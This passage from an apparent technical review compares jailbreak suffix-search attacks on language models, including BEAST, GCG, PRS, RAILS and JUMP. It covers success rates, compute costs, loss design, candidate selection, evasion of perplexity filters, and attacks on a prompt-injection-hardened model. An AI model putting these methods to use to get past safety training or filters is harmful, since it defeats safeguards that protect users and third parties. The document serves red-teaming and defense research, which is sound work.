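| Model | No attack | BEAST, 1 min | GCG, 1 min | AutoDAN, 1 min | BEAST, 2 min | GCG, 2 min | AutoDAN, 2 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7 | 89 | 58 | 20 | 96 | 92 | 32 |
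| Vicuna-13B | 1 | 82 | 26 | 22 | 93 | 58 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B | 43 | 83 | 72 | 68 | 87 | 82 | 80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| Guanaco-7B | 93 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Falcon-7B | 97 | 100 | – | – | 100 | – | – |
| Pythia-7B | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last three rows are nearly useless for judging an attack because those models comply with almost every request without one. Mistral-7B answers 43% of the requests without an attack. The two Vicuna models and Llama 2 are therefore the only real tests.

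On Vicuna, BEAST is clearly faster. With a beam size of 3, it reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 66% in ten seconds, and with a beam size of 15, it reached 98% in 2.65 minutes. But on Vicuna-7B, GCG reached 92% after two minutes, close to BEAST's 96%. The abstract makes a comparison more favorable to BEAST, with a "gradient-based baseline" (AutoDAN, not GCG) that takes over an hour to reach 70%. Sadasivan and colleagues left GCG out of the timed table in their February 2024 preprint and added it in the published version, which raised the highest one-minute ASR among the other methods on Vicuna-7B from 46% to 58%.

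The short time budgets also favor BEAST, because two minutes covers only about a tenth of a full GCG run on a model of this size. On Llama-2-7B, BEAST's 12% success rate is higher than the 7% of a truncated GCG run but far below the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported for full GCG runs.

In the preprint, Sadasivan and colleagues called the Llama 2 result a limitation. In the published version, they note instead that BEAST succeeded on almost every request for fake news. One of their examples suggests why. The suffix continues the user's sentence, and here it turned a request for political misinformation into one for an April Fools' joke. Llama 2 wrote a story about a candidate who had staged an alien invasion, which counts as a jailbreak when success is judged by a list of refusal phrases. Readable suffixes may be especially prone to this problem, because a model can respond to their meaning.

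At least on Vicuna-7B, most of the successes seem to be real. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, reviewed 50 attacked requests and their responses, with five workers assigned to each. They judged the model jailbroken 96% of the time, compared with 98% by phrase matching. The researchers report no such check for the other models.

The BEAST paper also tested a filter that rejects any prompt with higher perplexity than every plain AdvBench request. The filter cut BEAST's ASR on Vicuna-7B from 89% to 70% with one minute of search and from 96% to 70% with two, so the second minute did not help against the filter. PAIR, which writes ordinary prose, fell less, from 46% to 40% with one minute. The test did not include GCG.

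Fine-tuning Vicuna-7B to refuse prompts that BEAST had produced helped more. In new attacks on the fine-tuned model, ASR fell to between 15% and 45%, depending on the training procedure.

### Suffixes for many requests

To find one suffix for several requests, BEAST adds up the model's raw next-token scores (logits) across the requests before converting them to probabilities. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a token is unlikely to be selected unless it is plausible after every request. The search then ranks candidates by their total loss. Sadasivan and colleagues made two such suffixes, each from ten requests, and tested them on 80 others. On average, the suffixes worked on 84% of the new requests for Vicuna-7B and 68% for Vicuna-13B.

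Suffixes optimized jointly on the two Vicuna models also transferred to other models, with an ASR of 88% on Mistral-7B, 40% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12% on GPT-4 Turbo. The test had only 25 requests, so 12% is three requests, and Mistral's score is high in large part because it often answers without any attack.

*Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (Hsu, Su and Chen, 2025) found that a single universal BEAST suffix did poorly across a wider range of models. Its extension of BEAST, JUMP, maintains a set of suffixes. Each round, it picks some at random, extends each with sampled tokens, and keeps the best extension of each, which prevents extensions of one suffix from replacing the rest. For a new request, the attacker tries the ten suffixes with the lowest loss. Measured by phrase matching, at least one of the ten worked on 99% of unseen requests for Vicuna-7B and 48% for Llama-2-7B. Measured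 by Llama Guard 2, the figures were 96% and 47%.

The gain came with less readable prompts. Their average perplexity, measured with GPT-2, was 514 for Vicuna and 977 for Llama 2, compared with 30 and 160 for AdvPrompter, a language model trained to write suffixes. Sampling plausible tokens thus does not guarantee plausible text when a search then selects among the samples for a different objective. When Hsu and colleagues made the search prefer low-perplexity candidates, ASR fell by more than ten points on both Llama models. They recovered the loss by starting from handwritten templates. Rival attacks also tended to do best with the same templates, so here too part of the success is due to the handwritten prompt.

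### Re-tests in 2026

Later comparisons are less favorable to BEAST. Boreiko and colleagues had already dropped it after a first round on some of their models because other attacks scored higher. In *Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran BEAST and GCG on 50 HarmBench requests with 20-token suffixes. They generated ten responses per request and counted a success if a judge model accepted any of them. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested both attacks on 320 HarmBench and 520 AdvBench requests. They generated one response per request and counted a success only if both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged it harmful. The table gives ASR in percent, with BEAST before the slash and GCG after it.

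| Model | HarmBench, any of ten responses | HarmBench, one response | AdvBench, one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 94 / 98 | 44 / 22 | 25 / 29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 39 / 64 | 8 / 26 | 6 / 38 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49 / 63 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 85 / 93 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89 / 86 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | – | 17 / 19 | 15 / 23 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 13 / 7 | 5 / 8 |

GCG leads in 10 of the 13 comparisons, and by the most on Llama 2. The number of responses could explain most of the apparent disagreement between the two papers about how well BEAST works on that model. A suffix that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The same arithmetic applies to the original results. On Vicuna-7B, Li and colleagues measured a success rate of only 24% on AdvBench, even with refusal phrases as the judge. With five independent tries at that rate, about 75%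 of requests would count as successes. An attacker who can resend a prompt for free may care more about the higher figure. The single-response rate is more informative for comparing searches because it doesn't rise with the number of tries.

BEAST is still faster than GCG. In tests by Wang, Fu and colleagues, it took 23 to 26 minutes per model, compared with 211 to 288 for GCG. They also varied how many candidates each method considered on Llama-3-8B, using a faster implementation of both. BEAST reached 54% in 14 minutes with a beam size of 15, while GCG took 73 minutes to reach 54% and 141 minutes to reach 62%. They didn't try a wider beam, so it is unclear whether BEAST would have kept improving. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses BEAST as one of six standard attacks for testing defenses. It sets the beam size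 to 64 and samples 16 tokens for each suffix, which gives 1,024 candidates per round.

### Combining beams with other searches

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) modifies BEAST so that it no longer builds the suffix from left to right. The suffix length is fixed, and each member of the beam resamples a token at a random position, which makes the method much more like random search. The target was a version of Llama-3-8B trained to ignore instructions planted in the documents it reads. The modified attack succeeded on 80% of 20 test cases and ordinary BEAST on none. However, resampling may explain little of this difference, because the modified attack, unlike ordinary BEAST, first optimized its suffixes against copies of the model saved during the defensive training, when the defense was still weak.

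Gradient-guided search can also use a beam. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) run several short GCG searches and continue only the promising ones, instead of following a single suffix for hundreds of steps. Together with a new rule for choosing among suffixes, this raised the ASR of several GCG-type attacks and shortened their running time. Keeping several candidates therefore seems to help with or without gradients, so a comparison between BEAST and plain GCG mixes the effect of the beam with the effect of not using gradients.

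## Comparisons with gradient-guided search on harmful requests at equal compute

BEAST beat GCG on Vicuna in tests that lasted one or two minutes, and PRS beat it with the help of a handwritten template. Measuring the gradient's contribution requires giving both searches the same prompt, judge and amount of computation. Nurlanov and colleagues ran such a comparison on Llama-2-7B with RAILS, a random search that uses no template. With only the search loop left, RAILS succeeded about as often as GCG.

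### What a gradient costs

Most of the computation in a suffix search goes into evaluations. At their usual settings, the four attacks make very different numbers of evaluations per request.

| Attack | Usual settings | Maximum evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 500 steps of 512 candidates | 256,000 |
| PRS | 10,000 iterations, up to 10 restarts | 100,000 |
| BEAST | 39 rounds of 225 candidates | about 8,800 |
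| RAILS | 400 to 600 iterations of 1,024 candidates | about 614,000 |

These counts are only a rough guide to compute, because longer prompts take more compute to evaluate, and PRS runs the model over a long template every time. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) accounts for length with a standard estimate, in which a forward pass through a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token and a backward pass takes about twice that. *Claudini* (2026), which compares searches on random target strings, uses the same figures.

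The estimate makes it easy to price a gradient. Suppose that a step scores $B$ candidates, each in a prompt of $L$ tokens. The candidates cost $B \times 2NL$ operations. The gradient needs one forward pass and one backward pass, so relative to the candidates it costs

$$\frac{2NL + 4NL}{B \times 2NL} = \frac{3}{B}.$$

When GCG evaluates 512 candidates per step, computing the gradient adds about 0.6% to the step's compute. The 500 gradients in a full run take as much compute as 1,500 evaluations, while the run evaluates 256,000 candidates. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a smaller version of GCG, with 128 candidates per step, and added 50% to their compute estimate for the backward pass to account for GCG's other bookkeeping. Even then, raising or lowering that estimate by a third changed the total compute per step by only about 1% on large models.

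Dropping the gradient saves almost no computation in a search like GCG, though it saves memory and removes the need for the model's weights. A gradient-free search saves computation only if it evaluates fewer candidates, as BEAST does. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) puts one optimization step on Llama-3.1-8B at $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ operations for GCG and $2.2 \times 10^{14}$ for BEAST. At those rates, 500 steps of GCG would take about 19 times as much computation as 40 steps of BEAST.

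PRS scores only one candidate per iteration, so by the formula, computing a gradient each time would quadruple the compute per iteration. The gradient would be worthwhile only if it cut the number of iterations by at least three quarters.

A handwritten prompt can save far more compute than either choice. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared up to ten steps of GCG with up to ten tries of an attack that randomly picks one of eight known disguises for the request, such as role play or an encoding. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG had used about 400 trillion operations per request by the time it succeeded on half of the requests, compared with 23 trillion for the disguises. Ten steps is a tiny fraction of a normal GCG run, so the ASRs from this test are weak evidence about GCG at full strength, but the difference in compute helps to explain why templates have such a large effect on comparisons between attacks.

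### How RAILS works

RAILS starts with an arbitrary suffix and no template. Its search phase uses only probabilities, and its selection phase uses the model's responses.

1. Make 1,024 variants of the current suffix by swapping in random tokens.
2. Compute the loss of each variant and save all of them in a history.
3. Move to the variant with the lowest loss, and repeat for 400 to 600 iterations.
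4. Choose 100 suffixes from the history. Half are the ones with the lowest loss found at any point, and half are the best ones from randomly chosen iterations.
5. Generate the model's response to each of the 100 and use a classifier to find the successful ones.
6. Try up to 20 of those in the final test, which uses a separate judge.

The search phase of RAILS is very close to GCG without the gradient shortlists. Both score a batch of single-token changes and move to the best one, even if it is worse than the current suffix. On Llama 2, a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 single-token swaps, so 1,024 random ones cover at most 0.16% of them. RAILS can match GCG only if the best of these is about as useful as the best of 512 candidates drawn from the shortlists.

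The second difference is the loss. The token-forcing loss adds up the terms for all target tokens, so a suffix can score well by making the later tokens very likely while the first one remains unlikely. But the model never reaches the later tokens if it starts with a different word. Nurlanov and colleagues therefore combine the usual loss with what they call an auto-regressive loss. Its term for target token $t_k$ is

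$$\ell_k = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if the model's top choice is wrong at any position before } k, \\ -\log p(t_k \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The total weights this loss at 0.9 and the token-forcing loss at 0.1. The invented probabilities below show how the two losses can rank a pair of suffixes differently.

| Target token | Suffix A: probability | Suffix A: top choice? | Suffix B: probability | Suffix B: top choice? |
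|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.30 | No | 0.60 | Yes |
| , | 0.95 | Yes | 0.70 | Yes |
| here | 0.90 | Yes | 0.40 | Yes |
| is | 0.95 | Yes | 0.60 | Yes |

The token-forcing loss is 1.4 for suffix A and 2.3 for suffix B, so GCG would rank A higher. But if the model always picks the most likely token, A fails at the first token and B produces the whole target. The auto-regressive loss assigns A a value of 100 for each of the last three tokens, so B has a much lower loss. In effect, getting the second token right lowers the loss only if the first is also right.

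### RAILS and GCG with the same number of evaluations

Nurlanov and colleagues tested the parts of RAILS separately on Llama-2-7B. Every version, and GCG, got 250,000 evaluations per request and a 20-token suffix.

| Version | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Full RAILS | 80 ± 2 |
| One final attempt instead of 20 | 78 ± 3 |
| Without the auto-regressive loss | 77 ± 1 |
| Search loop only | 42 ± 4 |
| GCG | 45 ± 5 |

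The last two rows are the most direct evidence about gradients on harmful requests. Neither search had a template or a judge to help it choose among suffixes, and both were scored on a single suffix. The gradient made no detectable difference, but the spread is wide enough that GCG could be several points better or slightly worse. The experiment also covers only one model, a safety-trained one from 2023.

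Most of the jump from 42% to about 80% came from the selection phase. Removing the auto-regressive loss lowered the success rate by only about three points, and cutting the final attempts from 20 to one lowered it by about two. The 19 extra attempts add little because the selection phase has already tested 100 candidate suffixes on the same model and used the classifier to discard those that failed.

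Selection can matter this much because, as with PRS, a model can begin with the target string and still refuse. Gradients don't help with this because they are computed from the loss on the target string. Once a search has found many suffixes that produce the right opening, lowering the loss further helps less than checking which of them lead to a full answer.

Those candidates also need to differ from one another. Suppose each suffix has a 3% chance of producing a harmful answer. If the chances were independent, at least one of 100 suffixes would work 95% of the time. If the 100 were near copies that succeed or fail together, the figure would stay close to 3%. The suffixes with the lowest losses tend to be near copies because the search finds them at the end of its run by changing one token at a time. In the validation step, choosing all 100 by loss gave a success rate of about 78%, and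 the mixture of low-loss suffixes and suffixes from different iterations gave 86%.

The selection phase also takes little compute. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks* estimates that reading a new prompt and generating 512 tokens takes about $10^{13}$ operations on an 8-billion-parameter model. Doing so 100 times takes about as much compute as three steps of GCG, plus the compute the classifier needs to read the responses.

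This phase does not require a gradient-free search. GCG also evaluates hundreds of thousands of suffixes, though its standard version discards nearly all of them. Nurlanov and colleagues did not give GCG a history and the same classifier, so the gap between 80% and 45% is not evidence about gradients, and the fair comparison is between 42% and 45%.

GCG would probably have gained as well. Xiao and colleagues kept its gradients and its budget of 500 updates, but split the budget into ten runs of 30 updates and continued the four most promising suffixes for 50 more each. On Llama-2-7B, this raised GCG's ASR from 43.7% to 78.7%, nearly the same improvement that RAILS got from its selection phase. They chose suffixes using several measures based on the loss, including how many requests a suffix handled well and how it did on the hardest ones. ASR was 65.2% when they used these measures only for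 the final choice, and 55.0% when they used them only to decide which runs to continue.

Their task was different because they searched for one suffix that works on many requests, and they did not use a judge during the search. The close match between the two sets of numbers is therefore partly a coincidence. Still, keeping and choosing among more candidates produced a gain of about 35 points in both experiments, one with a gradient and one without.

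Few controlled comparisons of this kind exist. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, point out that researchers usually test each new optimizer on different models, with a different loss and other additions, which makes it hard to tell how good the search itself is. They reimplemented the main methods in one framework and compared 14 of them on jailbreaks with matched compute. Some little-used methods did better than the current defaults.

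### The headline results of RAILS

The main results of Nurlanov and colleagues cover five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The figures are ASR in percent.

| Model | RAILS | PRS | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 90.2 | 82.0 | 43.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 | 92.7 | 95.0 | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| Vicuna | 100.0 | 82.9 | 90.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen | 100.0 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 92.6 |
| Baichuan2 | 100.0 | 87.8 | 78.0 | 26.8 |

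RAILS works without a handwritten prompt, and on Llama 3 it nearly equals PRS, which uses one. But the table is a poor basis for ranking the attacks, because RAILS got up to 20 final attempts, chosen after it had tested 100 candidates on the model under attack. The table also shows RAILS's best results, and its Llama 2 figure is higher than the 80% that the full method reached in the ablation. A longer suffix may explain some of the difference, since suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on that model.

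Nurlanov and colleagues do not state how many requests they tested, but the number appears to be small. The percentages for RAILS fit 41 requests, since 37 successes out of 41 is 90.2% and 38 is 92.7%. If there were 41, each request accounts for 2.4 percentage points, and RAILS's lead over PRS on Llama 2 is about three requests.

The baselines come from more than one test. The caption credits them to Mazeika and colleagues and to Boreiko and colleagues. The PRS figures for the two Llama models and the GCG figure for Llama 3 match the results of Boreiko and colleagues, who used 300 requests. Most of the other figures are consistent with a test of 41 requests.

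RAILS often needs much less than its full budget. Its first success came after an average of 12 iterations on Vicuna, 22 on Qwen, 61 on Llama 3 and 173 on Llama 2. With 1,024 candidates per iteration, that is about 12,000 evaluations on Vicuna, somewhat more than the 8,800 of a BEAST run, and 177,000 on Llama 2, about two thirds of a full GCG run.

Although the search starts from random tokens, its suffixes often contain fragments of tricks from handwritten jailbreaks. Nurlanov and colleagues found bits of role play, code, technical jargon and misspelled words, but the most common fragments were formatting marks and phrases that interfere with the instructions. This suggests that a search without a template may recover some of what a template provides. Because RAILS needs no gradients, it can optimize one suffix on several models with different vocabularies, and suffixes found this way transferred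 to closed models.

### Why BEAST scores 12.2% on Vicuna

The most surprising result in the table is BEAST's 12.2% success rate on Vicuna-7B, since Sadasivan and colleagues had reported 89% after one minute. Much of the gap could come from how the two teams counted successes. Sadasivan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least one of five responses contained no refusal phrase, whereas Nurlanov and colleagues used a classifier that requires the response to be both harmful and relevant. The two teams also took their requests from different collections.

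Evaluation choices can greatly affect measured success rates. Sadasivan and colleagues found that BEAST succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against Vicuna-13B. Boreiko and colleagues measured only 32% on the same model. They used BEAST's usual settings with no time limit, but with their own system prompt, a stricter judge and one response per request.

Counting rules probably do not explain everything. If BEAST's 12.2% on Vicuna in the RAILS table means 5 successes in 41 requests, its true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 26%. Li and colleagues measured 44% on Vicuna-7B, well above that range, even though their judging was strict. The differences between models in the RAILS table are also hard to explain by the judge, which was the same for all of them. BEAST succeeded on 92.6% of requests on Qwen but did badly on Vicuna, which GCG broke 90.2% of the time. In the tests by Wang, Fu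 and colleagues, BEAST did well on both Vicuna and a newer Qwen model. A difference in prompt format or in BEAST's settings therefore seems likely, and the 12.2% should be given little weight.

BEAST rarely succeeds on Llama models when it gets one response and a judge reads that response. Several teams have found this, which makes it easier to believe. Boreiko and colleagues measured success rates of 3% on Llama-2-7B and 2% on Llama-3-8B, in line with the 0% and 4.9% in the RAILS table. Li and colleagues measured 8% on Llama-2-7B.

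### Searching under a fluency limit

A defender can block suffixes that look like gibberish, which might hurt some search methods more than others. Nurlanov and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with a perplexity filter strict enough to reject 5% of real user prompts. RAILS still succeeded on 38% of requests, GCG on 14% and BEAST on none.

BEAST scored 0% on Llama 2 even without the filter, so the filter doesn't explain its zero here. RAILS kept about two fifths of its headline rate and GCG about a third, so most of RAILS's lead existed before the filter was added. RAILS can also try up to 20 suffixes, and only one has to get through. The test therefore gives little reason to think that random search produces more natural text than GCG.

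In the larger test, Boreiko and colleagues adapted each attack to their filter on pairs of adjacent tokens. GCG applied the filter when it built its shortlists, and BEAST kept sampling until it had tokens that passed. The table gives ASR in percent on 300 HarmBench requests. The figure before the slash is for the ordinary attack without the filter, and the figure after it is for the adapted attack with the filter.

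| Model | GCG | PRS | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 36 / 24 | 82 / 63 | 3 / 5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 28 / 19 | 96 / 91 | 8 / 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9 / 8 | 95 / 80 | 2 / 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 / 7 | 97 / 96 | 5 / 6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 / 0 | 95 / 81 | 14 / 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24 / 22 | 94 / 91 | 14 / 14 |
| Gemma-7B | 14 / 14 | 46 / 45 | 0 / 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32 / 30 | 94 / 91 | 10 / 10 |
| Starling-7B | 61 / 56 | 96 / 96 | 16 / 15 |
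| Vicuna-13B | 70 / 60 | 98 / 95 | 32 / 32 |
| Average | 28 / 24 | 89 / 82 | 10 / 10 |

The filter does not reduce BEAST's success on average, as expected, since BEAST samples its tokens from a language model. But GCG, whose ordinary suffixes look like noise, still does more than twice as well as BEAST once adapted to the filter. At least for this filter, then, searching over almost any tokens and rejecting suffixes it would catch works better than sampling plausible tokens.

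Only PRS uses a template, so the template-free comparison here is between GCG and BEAST. GCG, the gradient-guided search, does better on average, but it also evaluates up to 29 times as many candidates. Comparing them at equal compute would require a much wider beam for BEAST or a much shorter GCG run.

Boreiko and colleagues measured the compute each attack used and found that PRS reached the highest ASR with the least. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B with no filter, the median PRS attack took $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations. A full GCG run on the same model, with 100 tokens in each evaluation, would take about $3.6 \times 10^{17}$, or about ten times as many. However, the attacks had different stopping rules. GCG stopped when its loss fell below 0.05, and PRS stopped when the probability of its target token passed 99%.

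A bigger problem is that PRS starts from a template and suffix made in advance. As Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge, the compute count leaves out the work of making them. In one of their examples, a successful PRS attack on Llama-2-7B used about $10^{14}$ operations, enough to run the model over some 7,000 tokens. Since every evaluation includes a system prompt and a long template, that allows a few dozen evaluations at most. The starting suffix was probably close to working before the search began.

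The same experiments show that a fluency limit can increase the compute an attack needs as well as lower its ASR. On those 50 requests, the filter cut the ASR of PRS from 90% to 62% and raised its median compute by half, to $5.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations. When the filter instead used Llama 2's own perplexity, the ASR was again 62%, but the median compute rose to $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ operations because the attacker had to run the model to check each candidate. A stricter filter held the ASR to about 25% on this model, but it rejected 5% of normal text instead of 0.1%, so it might block one ordinary prompt in twenty.

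### Random search with five candidates per step

Random search performs about as well as GCG in the RAILS ablation, where it scores large batches. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, found that it can also work with very small batches, on a harder problem. They removed the harmful request and optimized the entire user message, starting from 100 exclamation marks, to find a string of meaningless tokens that makes the model begin a particular harmful answer. Because the message contains no request, the tokens have to supply the subject as well as get the model to comply.

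The search goes through the positions in order. At each position, it tries five random tokens and keeps the best one if it lowers the token-forcing loss. The experiment used the target strings of 50 AdvBench requests and allowed 100,000 evaluations for each.

| Model | ASR (%) | Average evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 52 | 49,182 |
| Llama-2-7B | 62 | 33,536 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 38,229 |
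| Mistral-7B | 90 | 18,272 |

The success criterion was generous in that an attack counted as successful if a judge model gave any response from the whole search full marks for both harmfulness and relevance to the target. That gave each search thousands of chances to succeed, much as the history does in RAILS. The losses do not depend on the judge, however, and on every model the average loss fell close to zero within about 10,000 iterations, or 50,000 evaluations.

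This helps explain how a search can work without a gradient. The steady progress means that small improvements are common, since five random guesses would almost never include one if only a handful of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary lowered the loss at a given position. It also means that many small improvements together are enough. Rando and Vaiter also tried batches of 10, 50 and 100 candidates with the same total number of evaluations, and batches of five gave the lowest loss for strings of 100 tokens. Taking many steps with modest improvements therefore worked better than testing more candidates at each step.

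A gradient is supposed to help find the best change, but in a search like this one the compute it requires would no longer be negligible. With five candidates per step, it would take 60% as much compute as the evaluations, by the $3/B$ formula. Earlier researchers had used GCG to find strings of this kind, but Rando and Vaiter did not run it and leave that comparison to future work.

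## A comparison on random target strings at equal compute

In the RAILS ablation, random search and GCG succeeded about equally often on harmful requests. GCG did much better in a *Claudini* benchmark where the target strings were random tokens. It reached an average loss of 4.43, while RAILS reached 13.01. The best of the five gradient-free searches, a genetic algorithm, reached 10.51.

### Forcing ten random tokens

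The researchers implemented 33 published methods and used each to search for a 15-token suffix that would make a model produce a specific sequence of 10 tokens, drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. A target might begin "velvet }; Tuesday ino harbor" (an invented example). The user's message contained only the suffix. Each attack could use $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, including those for gradients, and the researchers ran it on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

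On a harmful request, an attack can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the search. The template may account for most of the success, the model may tend to open with "Sure" anyway, or it may already be close to complying. None of these helps an attack make the model output random tokens. A random target also involves no refusal to overcome and no judge whose mistakes an attack could exploit. Random sequences can't be compressed, so the suffix has to supply information about all ten tokens.

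Good suffixes exist for this task because the suffix is longer than the target, so it can contain the whole target along with something that prompts the model to repeat it. The researchers had AI agents write new attacks, and within eight attempts an agent running GPT-5.5 tried putting the target into the starting suffix. This reduced the average loss on new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.04. The researchers excluded this version because it improves the starting point rather than the search, but it shows that a high loss in the benchmark reflects a failure to find a good suffix, at least on that model.

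### What the researchers removed from each attack

Many of the 33 methods include parts designed for jailbreaking. The researchers removed most of these parts so that each method just minimized the token-forcing loss over the whole target.

PRS changed the most. The benchmark version omits its template, its prepared starting suffixes, the judge that decides when to stop, and the objective of making only the first token likely. It just replaces a few adjacent tokens at random and keeps any improvement. Best-of-N normally tries many independent random alterations of a prompt and uses a classifier to pick the most successful. The benchmark version instead uses hill climbing, which alters the best suffix so far and keeps the result only if the loss falls.

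The researchers left BEAST's procedure unchanged. At its usual beam size, one run takes about 3,150 evaluations to build a 15-token suffix, which is only a small part of the budget. They therefore ran many independent beam searches and kept the best full-length suffix. A wider beam might have made better use of the same compute.

*Claudini* lists RAILS as needing no adaptation but also describes every method as using the standard loss, so it is unclear whether RAILS kept its auto-regressive loss. That loss would put RAILS at a disadvantage here, because it gives little weight to later tokens until the first one is the model's top choice. The difference in loss probably didn't decide the result, since PRS used the standard loss and did only slightly better than RAILS.

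The researchers warn that a method with a low rank in their benchmark isn't necessarily weak, because it may rely on judges, fluency limits or first-token targets that don't help force random tokens. This clearly applies to PRS, which had the highest average success rate on harmful requests in Boreiko and colleagues' tests. The explanation fits RAILS less well, because its search loop came close to GCG on harmful requests without a template, a judge or a special loss.

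### Losses on five models

The main text of *Claudini* defines the loss as a sum over the target tokens, but the algorithms in its appendix use an average. The size of the numbers also suggests an average. If 13.01 were the sum for ten tokens, RAILS would have given each random token a probability of about 27%, which is implausible for one of the worst methods in the benchmark.

The table shows the average loss per target token on new targets, before any tuning. These losses can be compared with uniform guessing, which gives each token a loss of $\ln V$ for a vocabulary of size $V$. This is 10.4 for Llama 2, which has 32,000 tokens, and 12.5 for Gemma, which has 256,000.

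| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM (gradient) | 3.41 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 4.38 | 4.05 | 3.23 |
| GCG (gradient) | 4.15 | 3.55 | 1.78 | 5.04 | 7.62 | 4.43 |
| Genetic algorithm | 8.66 | 8.43 | 9.97 | 14.76 | 10.76 | 10.51 |
| *Uniform guessing* | 10.4 | 11.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 11.9 | 11.8 |
| PRS | 9.82 | 9.62 | 12.74 | 17.45 | 12.03 | 12.33 |
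| RAILS | 11.11 | 10.52 | 13.34 | 17.37 | 12.71 | 13.01 |
| BEAST | 11.34 | 10.94 | 14.91 | 17.98 | 12.74 | 13.58 |
| Best-of-N | 13.59 | 12.42 | 16.63 | 20.62 | 15.39 | 15.73 |

GCG beat every gradient-free search on every model. Its average loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 84 for each target token, compared with 1 in 37,000 for the genetic algorithm and 1 in 450,000 for RAILS. On Llama-2-7B, GCG and RAILS were 7 points apart, each with a standard deviation of around 1, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

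PRS, RAILS and BEAST did worse on average than uniform guessing, but they may still have made progress. A trained model puts nearly all its probability on plausible tokens, so random ones start out with far less than an equal share. One gradient method, COLD-Attack, finished with a loss of 17.77, which suggests that the starting losses were at least that high.

BEAST's low rank makes sense because it samples tokens that the model finds plausible in a user's message, and these are unlikely to force the model to produce an implausible string.

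The 21 best entries in the untuned ranking all use gradients, including older methods such as ARCA (7.11) and AutoPrompt (9.24), but some gradient methods did worse than gradient-free ones. GBDA and PEZ, which adjust continuous representations of tokens, averaged about 11 and finished behind the genetic algorithm. COLD-Attack did worse than Best-of-N. AutoPrompt finished far behind GCG, as it had against Llama 2 in Zou and colleagues' original tests.

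### Tuned and agent-designed optimizers

The researchers next tuned the 25 methods with the lowest average losses, leaving out one that would have required testing several helper models. They used Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, and ran 100 trials per method on Qwen-2.5-7B. The genetic algorithm qualified for tuning, but PRS, RAILS, BEAST and Best-of-N did not. The researchers then evaluated the 12 best configurations on new targets, and all 12 use gradients.

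Tuning lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26. The best tuned method, a GCG variant called I-GCG, had its loss fall from 3.43 to 2.51. Comparing these tuned losses with the untuned losses of PRS or RAILS would be unfair, but tuning alone seems unlikely to close their gap with GCG. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the model used for tuning, the largest improvement for any of the 12 methods was 3.4 points, while RAILS trailed untuned GCG by 5.1 points and PRS trailed it by 4.4.

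Some of the gains did not carry over to other models. ADC starts with a weighted mixture of tokens at each position and gradually narrows it to a single token. Tuning cut its loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on Llama-2-7B from 6.63 to 10.89.

Redesigning the methods helped more. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and tested about 100 optimizers, using the code and results of the published attacks. Its two best versions tied at an average loss of 1.85. Its most successful approach combined ADC with LSGM, a technique that rescales the gradient as it passes back through the network. On Qwen, one of the two best versions reached 0.27, compared with 8.62 for the original ADC. But on Llama-2-7B, both did slightly worse than ordinary GCG, with losses of 4.17 and 4.49 against 4.15.

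ADC's improvement is a reason to be cautious about the gradient-free results. ADC belongs to the same family as GBDA and PEZ, which hardly worked in Zou and colleagues' original comparison, yet a method derived from ADC now leads the benchmark, so a poor score can reflect a poor version of an idea. The agents worked mainly on gradient methods, so their results show how much those methods could improve, but not how much a gradient-free search might improve with similar effort.

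Optimizers that were good at forcing random tokens also worked well on at least one practical task. The researchers used the new optimizers to try to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in the text it processes, output the word "Hacked". The best agent-designed methods succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned baseline. Since both the new optimizers and the tuned baselines use gradients, this comparison doesn't show whether random search would have fallen behind.

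### Why harmful requests give a different result

The conflict can't come from the choice of model, because both experiments included Llama-2-7B and gave different results on it.

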